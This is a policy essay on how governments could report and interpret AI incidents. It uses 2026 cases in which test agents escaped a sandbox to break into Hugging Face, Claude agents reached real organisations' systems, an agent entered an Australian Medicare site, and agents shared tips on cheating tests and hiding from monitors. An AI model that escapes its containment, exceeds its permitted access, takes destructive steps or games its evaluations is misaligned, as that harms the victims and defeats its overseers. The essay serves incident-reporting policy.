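Criminals are now harder to tell from states. *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach* summarises a case that Gambit Security disclosed in February 2026, in which one person used two AI systems to attack nine Mexican government bodies over about seven weeks. Investigators did not link the person to any state. An operation of that size previously needed a team, so its size would have been some evidence that a state or an organised gang was responsible.

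People can also mistake AI activity for an ordinary problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May one of its teams noticed agents sending messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the July outage did not understand what this meant. They repaired the service, removed the exposed credentials and let the tests resume.

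### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

The resumed tests led to the break-in at Hugging Face. The company uses AI to sort its security alerts, and several alerts together revealed the intruder. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the intruder stole credentials and moved through the company's internal systems over a weekend. The company's log contained more than 17,000 events, spread across many short-lived machines and mixed with decoys. Hugging Face concluded that an autonomous agent had run the whole operation, but it did not know which model the agent used. It reported the incident to law enforcement.

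In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction. It covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, or nearly three a minute, day and night, for four and a half days.

The agents came from an internal OpenAI test of how well its models could attack software. OpenAI had relaxed some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and the test environment was supposed to keep them off the internet. Agents stuck on hard tasks escaped it and searched for solutions, which they inferred Hugging Face might hold. OpenAI had not told them to attack anyone. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed connected to such tests.

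OpenAI learned that it was responsible a week after the intrusion ended. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) sets out the exchanges. On 16 July, after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI asked whether the attack had affected it too. On 19 July, OpenAI began investigating after an alert about unusual activity in its own systems. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so, because the attacker had used them. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) confirms that OpenAI had not seen the connection before it contacted Hugging Face about the credentials. OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility on 21 July.

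If the victim had been a foreign government, Washington might have asked OpenAI on 16 July whether its agents were involved, and OpenAI would probably have answered that it had no reason to think so. The foreign government would then have received a sincere denial and, four days later, an admission, so it might well have thought the denial was a lie. A denial about an AI agent can be an honest mistake, which is rarely true of a government's denial of a missile launch.

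This ignorance was partly avoidable. OpenAI later found that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. An official question might also have prompted an earlier search. But OpenAI had not recognised its own agents from Hugging Face's public description of a tireless AI attacker. The companies made the connection through the stolen credentials, which both could match against their records.

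If the network had belonged to a Chinese ministry, its investigators would have found an intruder that used previously unknown software flaws, stole credentials and worked from a computer at an American cloud company. Hugging Face's co-founder Clement Delangue said the company had suspected a leading AI laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated, according to DW. Chinese investigators who reasoned the same way would have been right to look first at American laboratories. But they would probably have got the purpose wrong, because spying for the American government fits those facts better than an AI cheating on a test.

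Schneier writes that the same attack by a Chinese company's model "would be an international crisis". That is a guess about politics, and governments usually treat spying as something short of war. But a few of the agents took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data, and those steps would have looked worse than spying. OpenAI could read the agents' reasons in their messages and written reasoning, but an outside investigator might have seen only the damage and suspected sabotage.

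Looking for a sensible motive would not have helped either. Most of the agents already had the correct answers to their tasks. They continued because they believed the test would also check how they had found those answers. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in gained them nothing.

### Break-ins that the victims did not notice

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, staff had found six runs in which Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. The models had been told in the test instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access.

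Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed anything, so a duty to report what one observes would not have revealed these cases. They came to light only because one company's admission prompted another to search its records.

A foreign government that noticed such an intrusion would probably have suspected criminals, since the agents used simple methods such as exploiting weak passwords. The American agencies that investigated Volt Typhoon drew conclusions from its choice of targets, but doing so here would have misled investigators, because these victims were hit by accident. One shared a name with the invented target of an exercise. Another was a security company that Claude did not know existed. The company's scanner automatically ran a malicious program that Claude had published, and was one of 15 real systems to run it.

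Even with the full records, no single account of intent fits all the incidents. One model recognised that it had reached real systems and carried on. Another suspected as much, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. The newest model broke in, then stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic regards the incidents mainly as failures of its test set-up, and the misconfiguration supports that view, but a victim could reasonably care more about what the models did once they had reached real systems.

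On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered a foreign government's network when it got into an Australian website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agent could read non-public files and write files to an internal server. *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (The Straits Times, 2026) calls the incident the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

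OpenAI found the intrusion in August while reviewing its models' past behaviour. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event, by emailing a public inbox that staff checked once a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting. Staff read the email on 11 September and informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the agency responsible for cyber defence, on 15 September. They first asked OpenAI for details a week after that. The notice took five days to reach the right experts, a smaller version of the problem Norway had in 1995.

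The government had found no evidence that the agent had reached personal information, though the agent may have entered three other government systems. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay and the way OpenAI had given notice. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), explaining that it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving a detailed account, but accepting that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It also offered to help work out how developers and governments should disclose such incidents.

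Australia, a close American ally, learned of the intrusion and its innocent explanation at the same time. A rival of the United States that discovered the intrusion itself in June would have found strange files on a government server, with nobody to explain them. OpenAI could not have explained them before August, because it did not yet know about the intrusion.

Outsiders were the first to identify the source of the activity on the German wiki. Independent researchers found that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to the site, which they used for about two months to share tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. Roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, but this was weak evidence because anyone can choose such a name, including a state that wants to frame an American company. The activity also stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI web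 addresses came to the site, which was better evidence. Nolan recounts that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks.

On 16 October, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported break-ins involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI classed two of the new incidents as critical but had taken months to find them. Governments have so far responded mainly through regulators and investigations. The European Union may open formal probes of OpenAI and Anthropic in December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). This restraint is encouraging, but these governments already knew who was responsible, and none of them is an American adversary.

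### A hostile campaign for comparison

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to spy. The group targeted about 30 organisations worldwide, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions.

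Here too, Anthropic was the first to raise the alarm. It noticed suspicious use of its service in mid-September, spent about ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banned the accounts, and notified the affected organisations and the authorities. The public learned of the campaign about two months after Anthropic first detected it.

A victim looking only at its own network would have had trouble telling this campaign from the accidental ones. In both cases, an agent worked through many small steps faster than any human could, using mostly familiar techniques. The Chinese operators had told Claude that it was running defensive tests for a legitimate security company, so Claude's own account of its work could have made a hostile operation look harmless.

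A government that concluded it had found foreign spies would have been right in this case, but if it had identified only the model, it might have blamed Washington because the model was American. Anthropic could trace the activity further because it had records of the accounts and their users' requests. Security researchers criticised it for publishing few technical details that others could check, which leaves outsiders relying heavily on its judgement. If the group had run a downloaded model on its own computers, no company would have had those records.

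AI companies therefore hold much of the evidence needed to tell an accident from an attack, and governments can share it through a channel between them only if the companies find it and hand it over. Two governments could have exchanged messages about the Medicare website throughout June and July without either learning the cause.

### AI in missile warning sensors

There is much less evidence about models that misread sensor data. No publicly known false alarm through 2026 was caused by an AI model in a missile warning system. But governments do not publish error rates for such models or say much about where they use them, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that the models work well. Moscow learned of the American false alarm of 1979 because the story reached the press, and a short-lived error today could easily stay secret.

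American commanders want AI to help them handle information. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that AI could inform decisions faster but must never make them. That December, Congress adopted a policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither statement rules out using a model to sort detections before an officer sees them, and an officer can make a bad decision because of a model's mistake.

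Related systems show what such a mistake might look like. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program for recognising missiles in sensor data. It performed well under the conditions its developers had prepared it for. When they gave it data from a different sensor, with several missiles seen from a different angle, it was right only about 25% of the time, but its confidence stayed at 90%. The computer that mistook the moon for an attack in 1960 also reported high confidence. A missile-warning model would be especially prone to this problem because its developers have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to train it on and must rely on tests and simulations.

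People can pass on a model's mistake even after someone has caught it, as happened in a civilian false alarm in October 2025. An AI system monitoring security cameras at a school near Baltimore mistook a teenager's bag of crisps for a gun. Safety staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it, but the principal, who had not seen the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer. Armed police then handcuffed the student. In June 1980, the airborne command post in the Pacific similarly took off after the all-clear.

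Requiring satellites and radars to agree gives less protection if the same model interprets the data from both, because one flaw could cause the same error in both. An enemy might also feed a sensor signals designed to fool the model, and operators would struggle to tell this from an accidental error. They could still ask radar and satellite crews for the unprocessed data, as officers did in 1979 when they telephoned the radar sites, but this would only help if the crews still knew how to read it.

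Asking the other government would also work better here than in a case like Hugging Face. If a model reports missiles that do not exist, the rival's leaders can say whether they have launched any. They would not need to understand the model or find out what a private company's agents have been doing.

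## Separating noise from threat: when an anomaly should be reported

A government that asked its rival about every odd reading would soon stop getting careful replies, because even easy questions take time to answer. It needs a reporting threshold, a rule for which events it must tell the other side about. The only threshold in Article 3 is the phrase "could create a risk". American officers could work with such a vague phrase because they settled more than 99% of possible threats among themselves. Defenders of a large computer network see far more anomalies than a radar crew and can explain fewer of them, so they need a more exact rule.

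### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a government's defenders record 10,000 anomalies a year in the networks and sensors that serve its warning systems. Two are dangerous, meaning the government might treat them as the start of an attack unless the other side explained them. An automated test flags 90% of the dangerous anomalies and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These figures are invented.

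In an average year the test flags 1.8 dangerous anomalies and about 100 harmless ones, so only about 1.8% of the 102 flagged anomalies are dangerous. A government that sent a notice about every flag would send two a week, nearly all unnecessary.

Defenders could run a second test on the flagged anomalies. If it is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's, it will flag 90% of the 1.8 dangerous anomalies, or 1.62, and 1% of the 100 harmless ones, or one. About 62% of the anomalies that both tests flag are then dangerous. But if the second test repeats half of the first test's false flags, both tests will flag about 50 harmless anomalies, and the dangerous share falls to about 3%.

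| Tests used | Dangerous anomalies flagged per year | Harmless anomalies flagged per year | Share of flags that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 1.8 | 100 | 1.8% |
| One test with half as many false flags | 1.8 | 50 | 3.5% |
| One test with a tenth as many false flags | 1.8 | 10 | 15% |
| Two independent tests | 1.62 | 1 | 62% |
| Two tests that share half their false flags | 1.62 | 50 | 3% |

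### Why independent evidence matters more than a better test

A second flag is much stronger evidence if it comes from an independent test. Before any test, the odds that an anomaly is dangerous are 2 to 9,998, or about 1 to 5,000. The first test flags 90% of dangerous anomalies and 1% of harmless ones, so a flag multiplies the odds by 90, to about 1 to 56. A flag from an independent second test multiplies them by 90 again, to about 1.6 to 1. If the second test instead repeats half of the first test's false flags, its flag multiplies the odds by only about 1.8, because among the anomalies already flagged it flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 50% of the harmless ones.

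A single test would have to flag only about one in 9,000 harmless anomalies, rather than one in 100, for 62% of the anomalies it flags to be dangerous. If it caught every dangerous anomaly but still flagged one in 100 harmless ones, that share would rise only from 1.8% to 2%.

Defenders often can't tell in advance whether two tests are independent. The officers in Omaha in 1961 wrongly thought their telephone routes were independent, and two AI models that learned from the same data may well make the same mistakes. Defenders can check for this using records of past anomalies. In the invented example, independent tests should both flag the same harmless anomaly about once a year. If this happens ten times a year, the tests share a weakness, and a double flag is much weaker evidence of a threat than it seems.

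The best independent evidence often comes from another organisation's records. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which compares incident reporting in nine American industries, cites a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the aviation regulator's database and added information to another 7% that someone else had filed. In the Hugging Face case, the stolen credentials appeared in both companies' records, so each company's records supported the other's. However, several reports count as one if they all repeat the same newspaper story.

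A government that stayed silent until both tests flagged an anomaly would miss 19% of the dangerous ones, compared with 10% if it relied on one test. It could instead ask the other side after a single flag. The answer would in effect serve as a second test, because it may draw on records that the government's own defenders cannot see.

### When a notice is worth sending

Let *p* be the probability that a notice is needed. If it is, sending it brings a benefit *B*. If it isn't, sending it costs *c*, which includes staff time, some credibility and whatever the notice reveals about the sender's sensors. The expected gain from sending is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*c*. This is positive when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which rearranges to

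*p* > *c* / (*B* + *c*).

How sure the sender should be that a notice is needed depends only on the ratio of the benefit of a needed notice to the harm of a needless one. If the two are equal, the sender should be more than 50% sure. If the benefit is 99 times the harm, 1% is enough.

Because *B* includes only the harm that a notice can be expected to prevent, the formula does not recommend reporting every anomaly simply because a nuclear war would be terrible. Officers dismissed most of the American alarms of 1978 to 1980 before Moscow could have answered a message, so notices would have prevented little harm. *B* is larger when an anomaly stays unexplained for hours or days, as often happens in a network.

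The threshold should be lower for a quiet query than for a formal warning because a needless query does much less damage. Only a few officials see it, and it contains no accusation. A needless formal warning may lead the recipient to put forces on alert, and the sender might misread that alert.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a formal warning does 100 units of good when needed and 20 units of harm when needless. It is then justified when the chance of danger is above 20/120, or about 17%. A query does only 50 units of good but 0.5 units of harm, so it is justified above about 1%. A single flag, with its 1.8% chance of danger, therefore justifies a query but not a warning, while two independent flags, at 62%, justify either.

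If a government can either ask a question or send a formal warning, the warning is the better choice when 100*p* − 20(1 − *p*) is greater than 50*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above 28%. A low-risk way to ask therefore raises the threshold for a formal warning from 17% to 28%.

The threshold is lower for a query than for a stronger response only because a query reduces the drawbacks much more than the benefits. This may not be true if the recipient is behind an intrusion, because even a question would alert them.

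Wei and Heim point out that reporting systems rarely serve both safety learning and accountability well, because people withhold reports that could get them fined. The prospect of punishment raises the burden of reporting, *c* in the formula, so senders wait until they are surer.

### What happens when notices pile up

The formula treats each notice separately, but the recipient can investigate only a limited number. Suppose the government sends a query for every flag, and the recipient gets 102 a year but can investigate only 50. If it cannot tell which ones matter, it will investigate about half of the important ones. The expected benefit of a needed query falls from 50 to about 25, and the threshold for sending one doubles to about 2%. A single flag, at 1.8%, no longer justifies a query, so most of the government's queries are not worth sending.

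Staff who have checked the last 50 notices and found nothing will reasonably expect to find nothing when the next one arrives, and may leave it until the morning.

An individual agency has little reason to limit its own notices, because sending too many mostly draws attention away from other agencies' notices. A military command, a cyber defence agency and an energy regulator could each send a reasonable number and together send far too many. One national office should therefore decide what goes out, and the two governments could agree on how many queries a month each can handle. The limit should not apply to formal warnings, or a government might hold back an urgent one because it had used up its allowance.

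### The four questions of the health regulations

Governments already have a duty to report one kind of unexplained event. The International Health Regulations require them to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about events that may become an international health emergency. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) gives the full text with its latest amendments, which WHO says took effect on 19 September 2025. The United States rejected them.

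The regulations expect national officials to assess reports of urgent events within 48 hours. Four diseases skip the assessment questions because a single case is always notifiable: smallpox, wild polio, SARS and any new subtype of human influenza. For other events of possible international concern, officials ask four questions:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
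3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If any two answers are yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Otherwise it reassesses the event as more information arrives.

Officials don't need to know the cause of an outbreak to report it. The guidance gives an unknown cause or source as an example of an unusual event, so officials who cannot explain an outbreak already have one of the two yes answers needed to report it. The 2024 amendments specifically list clusters of severe respiratory disease of unknown cause among the events that officials must assess using the questions.

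Under the regulations, when officials have too little information to answer the four questions, the government should still keep WHO informed and consult it. Before 2024 the wording was only that it "may" do so. WHO generally must not share what it learns this way with other countries unless the danger grows or the disease spreads. Under the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, British officials notify WHO of a listed disease once they have confirmed it, but may discuss a strongly suspected case before then.

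Two other provisions fill gaps in Article 3. A government that finds evidence of a health risk abroad, such as an infected traveller or contaminated imports, must as far as practicable tell WHO within 24 hours. WHO can then ask the affected country to verify the event, and that country must at least acknowledge the request within 24 hours. *IHR Operational Processes* (Hamblion, 2023) reports that 66% of replies in 2022 arrived in 24 to 48 hours, so even a duty backed by an international organisation does not always produce a reply on time.

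### How well the four questions work

The test catches nearly all serious events but also flags many others. *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) applied it to 175 past events involving new or growing diseases. An investigator answered the test's questions using only information available at the time. Three experts, who did not know those answers, then judged with hindsight whether each event had been of international concern. The test flagged 124 events, including 44 of the 46 that the experts judged to be of international concern and 80 of the other 129.

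A little over a third of the flags were therefore right. A health agency can tolerate that error rate, since missing an epidemic is much worse than reading a needless notice. But about a quarter of the events in the sample were important, a much larger share than in the invented example of 10,000 anomalies. With the same error rates, the test would flag about 6,200 of those anomalies, and only two of the flagged ones would be dangerous. Edelstein and colleagues warn that false reports could become a problem even in public health if governments used the test more often.

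In practice, officials rule out most harmless events before they reach the four questions, and Edelstein and colleagues note that this should make the test more accurate than it was in their study. WHO's own surveillance shows how much filtering can come first. According to Hamblion, WHO staff scan about 60,000 pieces of information in an average month, detect 1,000 relevant signals, pass on 40 for closer attention and end up with 35 new events. Between 2007 and 2022, countries reported 4,861 events and WHO declared seven emergencies, about one for every 700 reports. The other reports may still have been useful, because an outbreak can need a response without becoming an international emergency.

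The study also showed which questions work best. Answers matched the experts' view in 96% of cases on travel and trade restrictions and 81% on international spread, but in only 58% on whether an event was unusual and 50% on whether it was serious. In a version of the test for AI, asking whether an event is unusual would filter out very little, because almost any activity by an AI agent could count as unusual at present. It would be better to ask about something that two people would judge alike, such as whether the affected network carries data for missile warning or nuclear command.

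At least at first, reluctance to report may be a greater danger than too many notices. *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations* (Anema, Druyts and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of the offices that handle these notices in 133 countries. About 23% worried that contacting WHO early might alarm it needlessly, and 28% worried about unnecessary media attention. Only about 10% worried about overburdening other offices. Asked about contacting a neighbouring country directly, 31% feared alarming its government. Two of the five researchers worked for WHO, and officials may understate their reluctance in such a survey, but the answers are consistent with the American silence of November 1979. Officials in 40% of the countries also needed clearance from two or three people or offices before notifying WHO, which slowed them down.

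Unlike a direct channel between two rivals, WHO has its own experts and is not a suspect. A government that asks a rival about an intrusion may be asking the culprit. The four questions are a useful model for deciding what to report, but they depend on a recipient that both sides trust to interpret the answers.

### Reporting rules for AI developers

The new AI laws make companies report, and they mostly require originator's notices. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the largest AI models. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

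- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

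The developer must tell the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering such an incident. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

All of these definitions assume that the developer knows its model is involved. They also set a high threshold for harm. The break-in at Hugging Face did not kill or injure anyone, so it could have qualified only as the fourth kind of incident, and only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. An incident could therefore alarm a foreign government even if California law did not require the developer to report it.

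New York's RAISE Act uses the same four definitions but sets a better deadline. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred, or from when it learns enough for a "reasonable belief" that one has, so a company cannot wait to report until it has finished investigating. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the same clause in the amended law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, gives the starting date as 1 January 2027. If such a deadline had applied to the break-in at the Australian Medicare website, which OpenAI found in August and disclosed on 10 September, the notice would have been due at least a week earlier.

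But that notice would have gone to an office in New York. The reporting provisions of both state laws let officials share reports with other government bodies but do not require anyone to tell an affected foreign government. The federal government could receive a report this way and send it through a channel with a rival government, but only if state officials recognized its importance.

The European Union's rules allow for more uncertainty. The EU AI Act's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link to its system or the "reasonable likelihood" of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. As adopted, the Act applied this duty from August 2026. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that a provider may send an incomplete report and complete it later.

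Separate deadlines apply to the most capable general-purpose models, including those behind the agents of 2026. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. For infrastructure disruption and deaths, reasonable suspicion that the model was responsible is enough. The company then sends an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The five-day category fits the Hugging Face break-in better than anything in the American laws, because it covers cyberattacks even when no one is hurt.

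The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, published a common framework for AI incident reports in 2025, with 29 criteria that countries can adapt to their own laws. The framework imposes no duty to report and sets no deadline. The OECD's definitions cover both incidents, which involve actual harm, and "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to an incident. Both terms apply only where an AI system is involved. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* says the EU wants its approach to align with the framework, which would make reports from different countries easier to compare.

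| Rule | What must be reported | Deadline | Does it cover unexplained events? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 3 (1971) | Unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war | Immediately | Yes |
| International Health Regulations | Events with at least two yes answers to the four questions | 24 hours after assessment | Yes, and an unknown cause counts as unusual |
| California's SB 53 | Four kinds of critical incident involving the developer's own model | 15 days after discovery | No |
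| New York's RAISE Act | The same four kinds | 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief | Only if the developer has reason to believe its model is involved |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents linked to the provider's own system or model | 2 to 15 days, depending on the system and the harm | Only if a link is likely or, for some harms, suspected |
| OECD framework | Nothing, as it is a voluntary format | None | No, an AI system must be involved |

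None of the AI rules would require a government to report strange activity in its own network, but they could help a government that sends a company a query. If details in the query matched the company's records, the company might have enough facts for a "reasonable belief", which in New York would start its 72 hours to report.

GCSP's July 2026 commentary *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* proposes a standard international list of critical AI incidents, to be reported within about 72 hours. The list includes autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm and behaviour outside intended limits, so it would cover more than the state laws do, but it too starts from a known AI system. Seventy-two hours is far too long for an event that could affect a decision about nuclear forces, although it would suit an intrusion that investigators find months later.

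One deadline and one definition are unlikely to suit every event. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a summary of a closed meeting of 36 experts in December 2025, describes the same dilemma in domestic law. Narrow definitions leave out near misses and early warnings, while broad ones create "excessive noise". One idea had support at the meeting, though not full consensus: require reports of severe incidents and open voluntary channels for near misses. This matches the formula's two thresholds, with a duty to report events above the higher one and an easy way to ask about events above the lower one.

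### What a useful notice contains

Article 3 does not list what a notice must contain, and the domestic forms are a poor substitute. California and New York ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally. A regulator may need little more at first, but a rival government also needs to know how sure the sender is and what the sender wants. The health regulations are a better model because a government that has notified WHO must then supply laboratory results, case numbers and the measures it has taken, and, when necessary, describe the support it needs.

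Six fields would cover most of what the recipient of a query about AI activity needs. In an invented case, staff at a commercial satellite ground station find early on 3 March that an intruder has been copying files. The station serves ordinary customers but also relays some missile warning data. The station's alert system has flagged the activity, but the telephone company has not yet sent the traffic records that could confirm it independently. The government decides to send a query at once.

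| Field | Entry in the invented query |
|---|---|
| What the sender saw | An intruder used valid access keys to copy configuration files, at about three requests a minute without a break. We have found no changes to the system. |
| Where | A satellite ground station that relays some missile warning data. The requests came from a rented computer at a named cloud company in your country. |
| Since when | From 17:05 UTC on 2 March. The activity was continuing at 02:10 on 3 March. |
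| Confidence | High that someone entered without permission. Moderate that an AI agent did the work. We have no view on who is responsible or why. |
| What the sender has ruled out | Our own security testers, the station's scheduled software and an equipment fault. We have not ruled out criminals or a third country. |
| What the sender asks | Please have the cloud company and your AI developers compare the enclosed fingerprints of the stolen keys with their records. Acknowledge within two hours, and tell us within 24 hours which records they have searched. |

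The confidence field records three separate judgements because a sender can be certain of an intrusion and know nothing about its purpose. If the query contained only one figure, a recipient might take "high confidence" to mean that the sender had already blamed someone.

If the sender states what it has ruled out, the recipient does not have to repeat those checks. This requirement also limits the number of queries, since a government that has to run checks before it writes will not write about every flag. The field should allow the answer "nothing yet", so that an urgent message does not have to wait for routine checks.

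The location is the hardest entry to write, because it reveals to a rival which commercial station carries warning data. The sender could describe the station only as a system of national importance, but the recipient might then treat the query as an ordinary crime report and leave it in a queue. The fingerprints are easier to share because each is a short code computed from a stolen key, so a company can check for a match without learning the key.

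The sender asks which records the companies have searched because a plain denial could be an honest mistake, as OpenAI's would have been in July 2026. An answer that two companies searched their logs for 2 and 3 March and found no match will still be true if a third company finds one a week later, and the sender will have less reason to think that anyone lied.

The sender could also state its own precautions, for example that it has moved the warning data to another station and has not changed the readiness of its forces. The sender should provide an update when the telephone company's records arrive, even if they show the alert was false. The recipient can then stop searching, and both governments learn how often such alerts are harmless.

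## The US–China incident channel of 2026, and whether states would use it

A query like the one about the satellite ground station is useful only if an office on the other side is ready to read it. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel that could give each country such an office, but by early December they had published very little about how it would work.

### What the two governments announced

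On Sunday 20 September 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The proposal left out American export controls on AI chips, and Beijing did not at first say whether it accepted. Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington began three days later, and by the time it ended on 25 September the two presidents had agreed to the system in principle. Neither government published a procedure, perhaps because five days was too short to settle one.

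The American text is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). It announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about the technology's risks and benefits, and one sentence adds that the two countries will establish a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes that sentence alongside the Chinese text of 26 September, which is almost identical but has "AI" in place of "SI". *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), a bulletin from the state news agency Xinhua, gives no further details of the channel.

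President Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence," but many people use that term for systems far more capable than humans. The difference is harmless if both governments treat the two terms as equivalent. If they don't, an official who wanted to avoid an embarrassing notice could argue that the channel did not cover a model that misreads radar data, because few engineers would call such a model a superintelligence.

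At the summit, the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on strengthening crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). An unexplained agent in a missile warning network would be both an AI incident and a military one, and neither government has said which line should carry the report. With two lines, each office could assume that the other had sent the message.

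### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest public description of the channel on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two sides had agreed to set up a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents. Bessent also expected them to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. He said the dialogue was partly meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He gave no start date for the channel and no details of how officials would handle an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

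Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against the security risks of AI and for keeping AI under human control. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole, not specifically for AI.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed, more specifically, that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden had affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, so Bessent's version covers more. Human involvement matters to the channel because a notice can prevent a mistake only if someone is still deciding what to do when it arrives. However, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve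 humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries the interview, reports no progress on the channel. Neither government is known to have announced by early December that the channel was open. The presidents expect to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What is still unpublished

Two days before Shenzhen, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) listed what the public statements leave out: who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report, and what either side should do after an alert.

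Without a reporting threshold, each government will decide for itself which incidents are serious. An American official might have in mind the theft of a model, while a Chinese official might have in mind an intrusion into a power company, and each could then take the other's silence as bad faith.

The channel's staffing matters because Bessent, who proposed it, runs an economic ministry. The people who would notice an intruder in an American warning network work for the military, and those who could identify a runaway agent work for private companies. A notice would have to reach both groups quickly.

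The lack of a rule on replies may be the most harmful gap. According to EconoTimes's summary, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries share neither criteria for giving notice nor an understanding of how to respond, so one could misread a technical event as an attack. An unanswered alert might even make this more likely, because the sender would also have to interpret the silence.

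The two governments may have settled some of this in private. The Americans and Soviets did not agree on standard texts for their hotline messages until 1976, five years after the Accidents Measures Agreement, so the new channel could still succeed with few details agreed at the start. But only officials had to know the US–Soviet procedures. A secret threshold for AI incidents would be of little use, because the companies whose records would reveal the incidents also have to know it.

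### Whose incidents the channel would cover

According to EconoTimes, Bessent described a way for either government to notify the other of a serious incident involving "its SI models". This most naturally means that each side would warn about its own models, whereas Article 3 calls for notice from the side that observes something nobody has claimed.

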